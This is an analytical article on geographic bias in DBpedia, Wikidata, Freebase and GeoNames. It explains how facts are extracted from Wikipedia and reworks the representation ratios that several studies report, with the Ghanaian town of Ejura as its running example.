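# Geographic Bias in Wikipedia-Derived Knowledge Bases and Its Effects on Models

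## How facts get from Wikipedia into a knowledge base

A knowledge base, which many researchers call a knowledge graph, is a collection of facts about people, places and things, stored so that a computer program can search and combine them. Search engines, question-answering systems and machine-learning models use these collections. Two of the largest free ones, DBpedia and Wikidata, have close ties to Wikipedia. Software builds DBpedia from Wikipedia's articles. Volunteers and automated accounts write Wikidata directly, and Wikipedia reuses some of what they enter.

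A knowledge base is geographically biased when the amount it contains about a place does not match what the place's population, or some other yardstick, would suggest. DBpedia and Wikidata both contain far more about Europe and North America than those regions' populations would suggest. It is harder to test whether this imbalance carries over to models that learn from these facts than to measure the imbalance itself. Understanding either one requires knowing how facts enter a knowledge base.

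### One town's article

A knowledge base stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lagos, country, Nigeria). The things that triples describe, such as Lagos, are called entities.

The English Wikipedia article on Ejura, a farming town in Ghana's Ashanti Region, consists of a few paragraphs of prose and an infobox, the summary panel at the top of many Wikipedia pages. Editors create the panel by filling in a template, a form with named fields. They mostly use the same template for towns, so the populations of Ejura and Leipzig are in fields with the same name, and a script can collect both without parsing the prose of either article.

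DBpedia, which began in 2007, relies on that regularity. Its software finds the infobox in each article's source text and copies out the fields. Field names vary between templates and between languages, so volunteers write mappings, which are rules that link a template to a class of thing and each of its fields to a relation. The classes (such as Town, River and Person) and relations (such as country and total population) come from the DBpedia ontology, a shared vocabulary with rules about which relations can join which classes. The exact class and relations depend on the mapping in force at the time, but the result for Ejura's infobox looks roughly like this, with plain names in place of DBpedia's long web identifiers.

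| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Ejura | type | Town |
| Ejura | country | Ghana |
| Ejura | is part of | Ashanti Region |
| Ejura | is part of | Ejura/Sekyedumase District |
| Ejura | total population | 70807 |
| Ejura | time zone | Greenwich Mean Time |
| Ejura | latitude | 7.383 |
| Ejura | longitude | −1.367 |

*pom migration*, a code change by the DBpedia developer kurzum that includes notes on the project's datasets, explains how rows like these are produced. The ontology assigns each relation a kind of value, and the software picks a parser to match. It looks for a date in a birth-date field, and if it finds none, it stores nothing. It converts measurements to standard units, so inches become metres. For links between two entities, the software then follows redirects, so that two names for one district lead to a single entity, and checks whether the relation allows the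 types of the entities it links. Statements that fail this check go into a separate file. Kurzum acknowledges that some of them are correct, because the type information may be incomplete if an article has no infobox or nobody has finished the mapping for it. A true fact about a town can therefore be left out of the regular file because the article at the other end of the link is thin.

DBpedia publishes one dataset that extracts any coordinates in an infobox, whatever they refer to, and another that uses the mappings to work out what they locate. For example, Alfred Nobel's infobox includes the coordinates of his grave near Stockholm. The mapped dataset assigns them to his resting place, but the generic dataset may assign them to Nobel himself. Such errors are separate from missing facts, and a town's entry can have both.

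Infoboxes also omit facts that appear in an article's prose. The prose of the Ejura article gives a population of more than 130,000 from the 2021 census (a figure that may count the surrounding district), describes the area as the largest maize producer in Ashanti, and mentions a yam festival. The infobox still lists the 2012 population of 70,807, so the triple does too. DBpedia keeps an article's opening text as a single block, but does not extract separate triples for the maize production or the festival.

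### Language editions and releases

Wikipedia has a separate encyclopedia for each language, and DBpedia turns many of them into separate knowledge bases. Lehmann, Isele, Jakob and colleagues counted 111 of these knowledge bases in *DBpedia* (2015). The English one was the largest, with over 400 million facts about 3.7 million things. The other 110 together had 1.46 billion facts and described 10 million things that the English one lacked. A town may therefore appear in several of them, with a different population in each.

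The common ontology makes the editions comparable. A German and an English infobox that both map to "total population" produce the same relation. In 2015, though, volunteers had mapped infoboxes from only 27 of the 111 languages. The mappings are also not enough on their own, since even an abbreviation for "million" needs an entry in a settings file for each language. *Amharic DBpedia Chapter* (2026) describes the first steps, nineteen years after DBpedia began, toward bringing in the Wikipedia of one of Ethiopia's main languages. Besides the template mappings, this required parsers for Ethiopian dates, a converter between the Ethiopian and Gregorian calendars, and another between Arabic and Ge'ez numerals. Articles in a language produce no triples until someone writes the code to extract them.

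Most users load the English edition or the general release on DBpedia's public query service, which takes its identifiers and most of its content from English articles. *Announcing DBpedia Release 2025-06* (2025), published by OpenLink Software, which hosts the service, reports 1,320,461,984 triples and 33,286,806 entities in the June 2025 release. The December 2022 release had 1,152,980,375 triples and 42,075,815 entities. Triples rose by 15 per cent while entities fell by a fifth, so the average rose from about 27 triples per entity to about 40. OpenLink Software describes the smaller list as "more focused" but does not identify the entities that were removed. If they came disproportionately from thinly covered countries, DBpedia's geographic coverage became more uneven without any change to Wikipedia, though it may equally have become less uneven. Figures for DBpedia's geography or size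 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which release they describe. Across all languages and datasets, the project's monthly output has passed 21 billion triples, about sixteen times the number on the query service.

### Wikidata, Freebase and GeoNames

Researchers often speak of these collections as if they were interchangeable. They are not, and the differences bear directly on geography.

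Wikidata is a sister project of Wikipedia with its own editors, rules and automated accounts. It has one entry per entity for all languages, whereas DBpedia has a separate extraction for each language. A correction to Ejura's infobox on English Wikipedia reaches DBpedia at a later extraction, but it reaches Wikidata only if a person or program makes the change there too. Wikidata is also much bigger. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) lists 8,075,658,375 triples and 240,446,477 entities in the "truthy" version alone, which keeps only the highest-ranked statements and leaves out their sources and qualifications. A finding about DBpedia's coverage of Africa may therefore not hold for Wikidata, or vice versa. The 2025 DBpedia release contains 136.7 million links that mark an entity as identical to one in Wikidata or another collection. These links make it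 easy to merge the collections, and also to lose track of where a fact came from.

Freebase worked much like Wikidata, with volunteer editors and bulk imports. Google bought the company that made it in 2010, closed Freebase to editing in 2015 and shut it down in 2016. The last data file survives, with the geographic coverage and errors Freebase had in 2015, and researchers have continued to train and test models on extracts from it.

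GeoNames is a gazetteer, a list of place names with coordinates and a type for each. Much of it comes from government files, and it contains almost nothing about people or events. It differs from DBpedia even in where it shows places of the same type. *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs* (Janowicz, Yan and colleagues, 2018) uses theatres to explain why. DBpedia, GeoNames and the Getty Thesaurus of Geographic Names, a reference work for art historians, all have a class for theatres. GeoNames aims to include every existing theatre, DBpedia has those of cultural or historical interest, and the Getty thesaurus has those that matter to works of art. Maps of theatres from the three therefore show quite distinct patterns, though each may be accurate by its own standard. A comparison of countries that relies on one of these collections reflects that collection's criteria for including theatres.

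### Why a missing place takes other facts with it

Janowicz and colleagues argue that places connect other facts, so a shortage of Ghanaian towns in a database matters to anyone interested in people or history, as well as to map-makers. Their example is Ford's Theatre in Washington, which links Abraham Lincoln to his assassination and to the weapon that John Wilkes Booth used. Without the theatre, a program loses one of the routes from Lincoln to the assassination and the gun.

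On 28 June 2021, security forces shot and killed two people in the town of Ejura. Wikipedia's article on Ejura mentions the shooting in a sentence, but infobox extraction skips the article's text. For the shooting to exist in DBpedia as an entity with a date, a place and victims, somebody has to write a separate article about it. Conversely, a village may have its own article only because of a footballer or a battle associated with it.

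Janowicz and colleagues therefore treat the distribution of places as a guide to the distribution of everything else. They plotted more than a million entities from the English DBpedia against population density and found that the two match well in Europe, Japan, Australia and the United States but diverge across large parts of Asia, Africa and South America. They write that the choice of English does not explain this pattern, because it largely persists in other language editions and in GeoNames. Their step from places to people and events is plausible, but they support it with an argument and an illustration, and did not count how many facts about people and events are lost with each missing town.

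### Data, schema and inference

Janowicz and colleagues separate three places where bias can enter: the data, the schema (or ontology) and the inferences that programs draw from both. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More articles about Ghana, for example, would help with the data but would not fix a schema whose vocabulary fits Ghana badly.

Data bias is the familiar one: the sources have more about some places than others, and the knowledge base copies the imbalance.

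Schema bias is bias in what a vocabulary can describe. Janowicz and colleagues observe that vocabularies for points of interest have dozens or even hundreds of classes for kinds of restaurant, bar and music venue, but only a handful for natural features such as rivers. They also reported that the Place branch of the DBpedia ontology, which had 168 classes as of 2015, was flat and uneven. It averaged 0.994 links per class, and over three-quarters of its classes scored near zero on PageRank, a method that rates each item by the links that point to it. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because any simple tree of 168 classes has 167 links, or 0.994 per class, and most classes in a shallow tree are at the tips, where no links arrive. Neither figure compares one region with another. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of research on social bias in knowledge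 bases, gives a better example for geography. Whoever designs an ontology may have to decide how many people a person can be married to. A limit of one would suit France but exclude lawful marriages in much of West Africa.

Inferential bias can arise even when every triple is true. Janowicz and colleagues extracted the popes, American five-star generals and American presidents from DBpedia, added the fact that all of them were men, and ran AMIE+, a program that searches a knowledge base for general rules. It produced, with very high confidence, the rules that popes, five-star generals and US presidents are male. Being male is part of the definition of a pope. The generals' rank is no longer in use, so that rule is correct but predicts nothing new. The rule about presidents describes history so far, and a system that used it to advise a schoolgirl would mislead her. Similarly, if nearly all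 the theatres in a knowledge base are in Europe and North America, a program can learn from individually correct entries that a theatre is probably in one of those places.

Inference also affects counts, so two copies of DBpedia with the same contents can return different numbers for the same country. DBpedia's regular type file contains only the most specific class for each entity, and kurzum advises people whose software cannot reason over the ontology to load a second file that adds the broader classes. Without inference or that file, a query for every "place" in Ghana will miss Ejura, which is listed as a town.

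Kraft and Usbeck's survey follows the stages of a knowledge base's life, from the volunteers who supply triples and the people who write ontologies to the models that learn from the result. Some knowledge bases also use language software to extract facts from running text, a stage that infobox extraction avoids because an editor has already marked who or what each field refers to. In one test the survey describes, such software was on average worse at recognising nonwhite names than white ones. Kraft and Usbeck found only 18 peer-reviewed papers from 2010 onwards that met their criteria. They cite Janowicz and colleagues for DBpedia's geographic coverage, so the survey and that paper are not separate evidence on that point.

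### Who uses these collections

Kraft and Usbeck list the main uses of knowledge bases as extracting structured information from text, answering questions, and link prediction, in which a model learns from existing triples to guess missing ones. Developers also attach knowledge bases to language models and chatbots to make their output more factual. OpenLink Software names Apple's Siri, Google's Knowledge Graph and IBM's Watson as systems that have used DBpedia, but the company sells related software and does not specify what data each system used.

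DBpedia now promotes itself to people building AI agents. It recommends that a program find a name in the user's question, look up the matching entity in DBpedia and pass that entity's properties to the language model as context. If the user asks how many people live in Ejura, the context would include the population figure 70,807.

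## Measuring representation in facts per person

DBpedia may well cover Ghana thinly, but a count of its Ghanaian entries cannot settle the matter, because Ghana has more people than Belgium and far fewer than India. The count needs something to divide it by. Dividing by the number of inhabitants gives a place's coverage density:

*D* = *n* / *p*

Here *n* is the number of entities or facts about the place and *p* is its population. Densities from different knowledge bases are hard to compare, since a collection ten times the size will have higher densities almost everywhere. The representation ratio removes the effect of size by comparing two shares:

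*R* = (*n* / *N*) ÷ (*p* / *P*)

*N* is the total number of entities or facts in the knowledge base, and *P* is the world's population. A ratio of 1 is parity, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the place has half the entries expected for its population. The formula also works with other baselines, such as land area. When population is the baseline, *R* also equals the place's coverage density divided by the density for the whole world.

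### Place names in Freebase and GeoNames

For *Geographic Knowledge in Freebase* (2014), Oxford Internet Institute researchers searched Freebase's 43 million entities for those with a latitude and longitude, and found 478,000, which they called place names. The United States had over 45 per cent of these and under 5 per cent of the world's people, so its share of place names was more than 9 times its share of population. Counting place names per person gives a similar ratio of about 10, since the United States had one for every 1,500 inhabitants and the world, with about 7.2 billion people in 2014, had one for every 15,000.

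| Country | People per place name | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 1,000 | 15 |
| Poland | 1,300 | 12 |
| United States | 1,500 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 2,000 | 7.5 |
| China | 300,000 | 0.05 |
| Indonesia | 470,000 | 0.03 |

Indonesia had the fewest Freebase place names per person of any country, and the United States had about 310 times as many per person. Massachusetts alone had far more place names than China. These figures count entities rather than facts, so a hill with two triples counts as much as Jakarta. Towns without coordinates are excluded.

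GeoNames, a gazetteer that draws on government files, has a less familiar pattern. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Mapping the GeoNames Gazetteer*, which uses data from May 2013, found a quarter of all place names in the United States. But Nepal ranked eleventh, with more names than India and the United Kingdom combined, and Iran had almost as many as Germany. Graham, De Sabbata and Ojanperrä, in *Uneven Digital Geographies … and Why they Matter*, put Asia's share of place names at about 23 per cent. Asia has roughly 60 per cent of the world's people, so the ratio of its share of names to its share of population was near 0.4.

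The results depend on which names are counted. When the Oxford researchers kept only cities and towns, Europe's share rose sharply and the densities in Africa and Asia fell, because most of the places that GeoNames lists in Africa and Asia have a recorded population of zero. Nepal's large number of names therefore does not show how much GeoNames contains about where Nepalis live.

### DBpedia: a map and a few numbers

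The usual evidence for DBpedia's imbalance is a map by Janowicz and colleagues that compares the locations of its entities with population density. The map is good evidence that large parts of Africa, Asia and South America have few entries, but it cannot show how few. Janowicz and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, totals by country or ratio, and a million markers on a small world map merge into solid patches, so a district with five entities per square kilometre can look the same as one with fifty.

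Later writers, including Kraft and Usbeck, have relied on it nonetheless. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a survey of the field, lists comparing the distribution of located entities with population density among the standard measures of representativeness, but gives no figures.

In *Representativeness of Knowledge Bases with the Generalized Benford's Law*, Soulet, Giacometti and colleagues (2018) counted 4,493 DBpedia entities concerning Yemen, a country of more than 26 million people, and 3,922 concerning the Disney company. They also studied the relation that gives a place's population. For each country, they estimate how many population figures are missing and give the fraction of the needed total that is present. The number of figures DBpedia holds can be calculated from these two values.

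| | DBpedia, France | DBpedia, Yemen | Wikidata, France | Wikidata, Yemen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population figures held | about 37,300 | about 380 | about 40,200 | about 33,900 |
| People per figure | 1,800 | 69,000 | 1,700 | 770 |
| Representation ratio | 13 | 0.3 | 14 | 29 |

In DBpedia, France is better represented than Yemen, roughly as the map would suggest. France may have had a further advantage, because the paper's overall audit uses a version labelled "DBpedia (France)" and the population figures may come from it too. In Wikidata, Yemen comes out ahead of France. Yemen had about 10 per cent of Wikidata's population figures but only a third of a per cent of the world's people. The most likely explanation is that somebody had imported a long list of Yemeni villages. For the same relation and year, the ratio of Yemen's share of figures to its share of people is 0.3 in DBpedia and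 29 in Wikidata, although researchers often treat the two knowledge bases as substitutes.

### People in Wikidata

*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) compared the citizenship, birthplace, gender, ethnicity and languages of 6,505,428 people in Wikidata with figures for the world, using records downloaded on 6 August 2026. Only 2,489,203 of these people, or 38.26 per cent, had a stated citizenship. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53 per cent of the citizenship statements but 14 per cent of the world's population.

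Those shares, 53 per cent of statements and 14 per cent of people, give a representation ratio of 3.8. Kronk reports 5.50, which would require a population share near 9.6 per cent. The difference may come from which countries count as Western, which Kronk does not list. The United States, Canada and all of Europe, including Russia, together have about 14 per cent of the world's people. If the 53 per cent leaves out Eastern Europe while the 14 per cent includes it, 3.8 is too low. Kronk reports a ratio of 0.27 for nationalities of the "Global South", also without listing them. All countries outside Western Europe and North America together have 47 per cent of statements and 86 per cent of people, a ratio of 0.55.

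Kronk placed each birthplace on a grid that classifies the earth's surface by population density. Kronk counted both cities and towns as urban, so "rural" here means villages and open country. A town like Ejura would probably count as urban. Of the 1,843,024 birthplaces that Kronk could classify, 45,667, or 2.48 per cent, were rural. By comparison, 27.4 per cent of the world's population is rural, which gives a ratio of 0.09. Kronk reports 0.07, though the reported urban ratio of 1.34 agrees with the shares. The grid describes the present, so someone born in the nineteenth century in a village that a city absorbed in 1950 counts as urban.

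The 2.49 million people with a stated citizenship have 5,178,210 citizenship statements, an average of more than two each. Some people do have several, because Wikidata can record a German as a citizen of the German Empire, the Weimar Republic and West Germany in turn. The download may also have repeated a row for each combination of a person's other attributes. Either way, the 53 per cent is a share of statements, and the share of people may differ.

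The selection of Kronk's 6.5 million people is also odd. A query in *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, had already returned 10,298,074 people in 2022, so the sample is a subset. Everyone in it has a name recorded in English, but only 68.2 per cent have one recorded in German. Kronk's query may have dropped everyone without an English name. If so, it removed people described only by non-English-speaking editors, and part of the imbalance Kronk measured comes from how the data was downloaded.

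Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021) found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*. They sorted the 50 most frequent countries of citizenship by hand into seven regions and compared each region's representation in Wikidata with its share of the living population.

| Region | Share of Wikidata citizenships (%) | Share of population (%) | Ratio |
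|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 57.10 | 8.80 | 6.5 |
| North America | 16.47 | 5.45 | 3.0 |
| South America | 3.62 | 7.38 | 0.49 |
| Pacific Islands | 2.76 | 5.66 | 0.49 |
| Middle East | 1.97 | 5.55 | 0.35 |
| Asia | 18.06 | 55.26 | 0.33 |
| Africa | 0.00 | 11.90 | 0 |

The table shows zero for Africa because it covers only the top 50 countries, none of which is African, so it leaves out the Africans who are in Wikidata. The regions are also defined unusually. The "Pacific Islands" have 5.66 per cent of the world's population, or about 440 million people. That is ten times the population of Oceania, so the region must include some large Asian countries, most likely Indonesia and the Philippines.

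The ratio for Europe and North America together was 5.2 in 2021 and 3.8 in 2026, the latter calculated from Kronk's shares. This drop is not reliable evidence of progress, because the top-50 cut-off inflated the first figure and the two studies selected and grouped people differently. Kronk says that a single download cannot show a trend.

### Indonesia and Norway

In Kronk's list, overrepresentation is not limited to Western countries, and its extent varies widely among them. Indonesia, which had the lowest density in Freebase, has 4.07 per cent of Wikidata's citizenship statements and about 3.5 per cent of the world's population, a ratio of 1.2. The United States has 9.54 per cent of the statements and a ratio of about 2.3. Norway has fewer than 6 million people but 3.39 per cent of the statements, which gives it a ratio near 50 and about one statement for every 32 living Norwegians.

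Large imports can raise the ratio for a single category in a single country, so a high ratio does not mean that Norway matters fifty times as much as its size suggests or that Indonesia now has fair coverage. Such imports are one cause of the gap in representation. Indonesia's ratios are 0.03 for places and 1.2 for people, from different knowledge bases twelve years apart, which makes it hard to call a country simply under-represented. Kronk recommends that editors concentrate on biographies from Southeast Asia, among other regions, because representation per head is lowest there. But Indonesia, with about two-fifths of Southeast Asia's people, is above parity in Kronk's own figures, so the recommendation should target areas smaller than a region.

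### Whether population is the right baseline

Most of these studies divide by population without much argument. Spelled out, the case for doing so needs four premises:

1. A place with more people has more things that somebody might record.
2. The number of such things per person is about the same everywhere.
3. The population of today is a fair stand-in for the people and events of the past.
4. The knowledge base aims at the whole world, without a preferred subject or region.

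According to an article from the Oxford Internet Institute, a country's population will probably affect how many activities, places and practices there are to write about. This is hard to dispute for towns, schools and politicians, but it is false for mountains and rivers. In 2014 only four countries outside Europe and North America (Australia, China, India and Japan) had more Freebase place names than Antarctica. Antarctica has hundreds of mountains in the database but no permanent inhabitants, so its number of facts per person is undefined.

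Land area is a better denominator than population for physical features, and the choice greatly changes the size of the gap. Graham and colleagues note that Egypt and Iceland had the same number of points in OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-edited world map, although Egypt is ten times as big and has 250 times the population. Iceland's advantage is therefore tenfold by area and 250-fold per person. Wikipedia is also uneven by land area. Just over half of 3,336,473 articles with coordinates, in 44 languages, were about places in a region covering about 2.5 per cent of the world's land. The region's share of articles was therefore about 20 times its share of land, but it is also densely populated, so this ratio reflects population density as well as bias.

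Critics are most likely to attack the assumption of an equal rate per person. A knowledge base that records notable things should have more entries for a country with more of them, and countries may differ in how many theatres or film studios they have per head. Measuring coverage against a fixed outside list would avoid this problem. A review in the Semantic Web journal describes a study that looked up the world's billionaires in Wikidata and Wikipedia to see whether coverage varied with birthplace. But such lists exist mainly for people and institutions that somebody has already thought worth recording. If the same publishers and archives decide both who is notable and who gets an entry, a ratio based on notability will be close to 1 however much they overlooked.

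Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025), in *Filling in the Blanks?*, a review of 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata, distinguish two kinds of gap. Intrinsic gaps come from what Wikidata's editors do, while extrinsic gaps reflect the world or the sources and may not be gaps in the usual sense. Their example of an extrinsic gap is a country that has elected few women to the European Parliament, where editors could balance the data only by falsifying it. They class the thinner coverage of non-Western artists as intrinsic because it does not match those artists' number or notability. The distinction is sound, but applying it requires an independent measure of notability, and such measures are scarce.

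Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison uses living people as a baseline for dead ones, and the effect of this flaw is easier to test. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (Koch, Stojkoski and Hidalgo, 2025) covers 237,000 people born between 1100 and 1900 who had an identifiable occupation and an article in at least two Wikipedia languages. Of these, 77.9 per cent had lived in Europe or North America. Those regions had 18.75 per cent of the world's population in 1820, so they were overrepresented by a factor of 4.2. Using today's share of about 14 per cent would have given 5.6, so the historical baseline removes about a quarter of the apparent imbalance. Koch and colleagues limited their own economic estimates to Europe and North America because they considered the imbalance in their data serious.

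Representation in a volunteer project can also be measured per internet user, since internet users are the people able to read and edit it. The United States had about 10 per cent of the world's internet users when it had over 45 per cent of Freebase's place names, a ratio of about 4.5, compared with more than 6 by land area and more than 9 by population. But internet access is one of the suspected causes of the gap, so a country with few users would appear fairly covered because it was cut off. Page views have the same weakness as a measure of what readers want. Still, Ripoll and colleagues report a page-view study by Abián and others that found the gap between countries of citizenship was larger than readers' information needs would suggest.

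Population is the best of these denominators for a general collection, mainly because governments count people for reasons unrelated to encyclopedias. It is a poor choice for mountains, and historical figures should be compared with the population of their own time. None of the alternatives brings the ratio close to 1 for the United States in Freebase, or for Europe and North America among historical figures.

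### Missing statements and absent entities

The citizenship ratios all exclude the 62 per cent of people in Kronk's data who have no citizenship stated. A database may have an entry for a Ghanaian chemist but leave the citizenship field blank (a missing statement), or it may have no entry for the chemist at all (an absent entity). Researchers can count only the missing statements.

Kronk classifies the missing values using a scheme devised by the statistician Donald Rubin. Values are missing completely at random if the gaps follow no pattern. They are missing at random if the pattern depends only on recorded data, such as how many Wikipedia editions have an article on the person. They are missing not at random if the pattern depends on the missing value itself, for instance if editors omit citizenship more often when it is Ghanaian. A standard test ruled out the first case. Regressions on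 200,000 randomly chosen people suggested that citizenship and birthplace are missing at random, while ethnicity and sexual orientation are not. Kronk acknowledges that no regression can prove this, since proof would require the missing values.

Bounds are safer here than tests. The bounds below treat the 53 per cent as a share of people. If nobody with a blank citizenship comes from Western Europe or North America, those regions have 20 per cent of everyone in the download and a ratio of 1.4. If everyone with a blank citizenship comes from those regions, the ratio is 5.9. The regions are therefore over-represented even under the least favourable assumption, but the ratio could be almost anywhere in that range.

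The figure for rural birthplaces is less certain. Kronk could not classify the birthplaces of another 508,270 people, often because the place's entry had no coordinates. These places are probably more rural than the rest, since Kronk suggests adding coordinates to the entries for small towns and villages. If all of them were rural, the rural share would rise from 2.48 to 23.6 per cent and the ratio from 0.09 to 0.86. A further 4,154,134 people had no stated birthplace.

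Even a stated birthplace is only a rough guide to where a person belongs. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (2015) assigns everyone to the country that now contains their birthplace, and its creators ask whether Neruda, Picasso or Hemingway would be as famous without the Parisian art scene. Athletes and artists who move to richer countries are counted under the countries they left, so counting by birthplace tends, if anything, to overstate the representation of poorer countries.

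Absent entities are harder to count, because the number that ought to be present is unknown. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, observe that people need to know whether and where a knowledge base is incomplete before they can complete it. For places, a more detailed collection can serve as a basis for comparison. *WorldKG* (2021), a project that turns OpenStreetMap into a knowledge base, reports that DBpedia and Wikidata each cover only a small fraction of the locations in OpenStreetMap. OpenStreetMap is itself geographically biased, since about 80 per cent of its content in 2013 lay in high-income countries.

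The two kinds of absence multiply:

facts per person = entities per person × facts per entity

Ripoll and colleagues report that Western artists in Wikidata typically have four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks nine times as many as non-Western artworks. If a non-Western country also has a fifth as many artists with entries per person as a Western country, the gap is five to one in entries but twenty to one in facts. Ratios based on place names or numbers of people, including most of those above, capture only the difference in the number of entries. Ripoll and colleagues found no standard framework for measuring such gaps, and say this makes results hard to compare across studies.

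### Changing the size of the unit

Europe had a third of Freebase's place names in 2014 and about a tenth of the world's people, a ratio of a little over 3. Within Europe, Slovenia's ratio was 15 and Ukraine's was below 0.5. Sub-Saharan Africa looked uniformly sparse as a region, but South Africa had counts comparable to those of most European countries. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, in which the same points give different results when the boundaries or scale change. *Making Geographic Space Explicit in Probing Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Currier and Janowicz, 2024) criticizes tests of AI systems that use only countries as units, which it calls "as deceiving as gerrymandering".

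A national ratio near 1, such as Indonesia's in Wikidata, can combine a well-covered capital with sparsely covered provinces, and only a breakdown by province would show this. But many provinces will have only a few entries each, so one new article can double a ratio. The Oxford map of GeoNames avoids borders by using a grid of squares a tenth of a degree on each side. These squares cover less ground towards the poles, about half as much at Oslo's latitude as at the equator, so Norwegian squares look emptier than they should beside Kenyan ones.

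Borders can also mark real differences in the data. Acheson, De Sabbata and Purves (2017) studied how the coverage of GeoNames and the Getty thesaurus varies across country boundaries and by type of feature. When a gazetteer imports a whole national file, its density can change sharply at the border, and grid cells that straddle the border will blur that change. It is reasonable to compute the ratio at two or three scales and distrust any conclusion that holds at only one.

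### First digits as a test without a baseline

Soulet and colleagues tried to measure representativeness without an outside baseline. A knowledge base with half the towns in Yemen is incomplete, but if its mix of large and small towns matches the real mix, it is representative and statistics drawn from it will be sound. DBpedia was not representative at the time, since 99 per cent of its places in Yemen had more than 1,000 inhabitants. A program relying on it would conclude that Yemen has hardly any villages.

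The method relies on Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many collections of numbers. In lists of town populations or river lengths, about 30 per cent of the figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Growth by percentages explains much of this. A town of 1,000 that grows by 30 per cent a year passes through 1,300 and 1,690 before it reaches 2,197, so it spends longer among numbers that begin with 1. Soulet and colleagues use a generalised form, in which the share of numbers with first digit *d* is

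*B*(*d*) = [(1 + *d*)^α − *d*^α] / (10^α − 1)

As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary Benford's law, and at α = 1 all nine first digits are equally common. The program uses a preset α for relations whose real distribution is known, such as population. For others, it finds the α that best fits the available data, assuming the complete data would follow the same curve. It can also handle non-numerical facts by counting them and using the first digits of the counts, such as the number of films each actor appears in.

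The estimate of missing facts also assumes that every recorded fact is correct, so only adding facts can repair the distribution. Suppose a knowledge base has 100 town populations and 40 of them begin with 1. Under the ordinary form of Benford's law, 30.1 per cent should begin with 1, so 40 such figures require a total of 133, and at least 33 figures are missing. The program repeats this calculation for every digit, keeps the largest total, and divides the number of facts in the knowledge base by it. If 133 were the largest total, the score would be 100/133, or 0.75.

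To test this, Soulet and colleagues took the populations of French towns and deleted them in different orders. When they removed the smallest or the largest towns first, the score tracked the true fraction remaining quite closely. With more than 22,000 towns left and α known, the estimated total was within 5 per cent of the true total. When they deleted towns at random, the score stayed around 0.95 as long as a few thousand remained. This is correct by their definition, since a random sample is representative, but a knowledge base could lose nine-tenths of a country's towns at random and still score highly. The method also needs values that span at least a factor of ten, so it can't be used on people's heights.

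In the audited version of DBpedia, the score was 0.719 across 2,920 relations, which cover 63 per cent of the facts, and at least 46 million facts were missing. The missing-facts total does not show which places those facts concern. Measuring geographic differences requires a separate run for each country. In the published runs for population in DBpedia, France scored 0.970 and Yemen 0.829.

The Yemeni score corresponds to at least 78 missing population figures. In the same study, Wikidata held about 33,900 such figures for Yemen and DBpedia about 380. Even if Wikidata listed some villages several times, DBpedia probably lacked thousands. The 78 is a valid lower bound, as expected from the theory, but someone who read it as an estimate would conclude that the missing figures could be added in a few afternoons.

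## Why some places generate more facts than others

In 2018, Wikidata held about 90 times as many population figures for Yemen as DBpedia did. The difference comes from how facts get recorded, not from Yemen's wealth, size or history. Either a volunteer with an internet connection takes an interest in a place and finds something published about it, or somebody runs a program that copies in a whole list at once. Countries differ at each of these steps.

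### Population, broadband and edits

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute made the main attempt to explain the pattern statistically. They used geotagged articles (those with coordinates attached) from the November 2012 versions of 44 Wikipedia language editions. According to the institute's *The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* (2014), they dropped any article with more than four geotags, which is usually a list, and placed each of the others at its most frequent geotag. French and Polish articles about the same Belgian town count separately, which raises the total for Europe, where many languages have large encyclopedias.

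*Uneven Geographies of User-Generated Information* (Graham, Hogan and colleagues, 2014) uses a regression to predict how many articles a country has from its population, its broadband access, and the number of Wikipedia edits that come from it. Graham's summary, *What explains the worldwide patterns in user-generated geographical content?* (2014), attributes "a large part" of the variation to these three factors but gives no figure. The Oxford Internet Institute's project page, *Who represents the Arab world online?*, ranks broadband as a stronger factor than population, education or GDP.

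Using the number of edits from a country to explain the number of articles about it is awkward, because someone in Sweden who creates an article on a Swedish village adds to both counts, and a country with many articles gives its residents more to correct. The regression is therefore better evidence of correlation than of causation. Graham and colleagues conclude that better connectivity is necessary for coverage but not sufficient. It is doubtful that connectivity is necessary for coverage in a knowledge base, because a programmer in Stockholm can add a village that has no internet connection.

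The evidence for "not sufficient" comes from the residuals, the differences between a country's actual number of articles and the number the formula predicts. The three factors help explain why much of sub-Saharan Africa has few articles, but most of the Middle East and North Africa has fewer than predicted. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates fall far short even though they are rich and well connected. Graham contrasts the region with Britain, Sweden, Japan and Germany, which have extensive coverage and strong editing cultures in their own languages.

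Graham suggests several possible reasons why the Gulf states fall below the prediction: attitudes to sharing information, a lack of local volunteer organisations, disputes among editors, and the appeal of writing about better-covered places. Migration may also contribute, since most residents of Qatar and the Emirates are foreign nationals, who count towards the population and broadband figures but may prefer to write about home. The formula does not distinguish between these explanations.

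*What is stopping greater representation of the MENA region?* (Graham, 2014) collects further obstacles that editors from the region described. Few of Wikipedia's policy discussions exist in Arabic. A separate Egyptian Arabic edition has split the available effort. Some editors said that Syrian officials had asked them how to remove critical content, or how to identify the people who had added it. These accounts come from active Wikipedians at workshops, so they leave out everyone who gave up or never started. Nobody has measured how many articles each obstacle prevents.

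### Who edits, and about where

*Digital Divisions of Labor and Informational Magnetism* (Graham, Straumann and Hogan, 2015) examines who edits Wikipedia articles about places. According to the University of Oxford's press release on the paper, *Study maps how the world view is ‘shaped by Wikipedia editors’* (2015), nearly half of all edits to these articles from 2001 to February 2013 came from the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany and Italy, which together have about 8 per cent of the world's people. Over the same period, the Netherlands had more editors than all of Africa.

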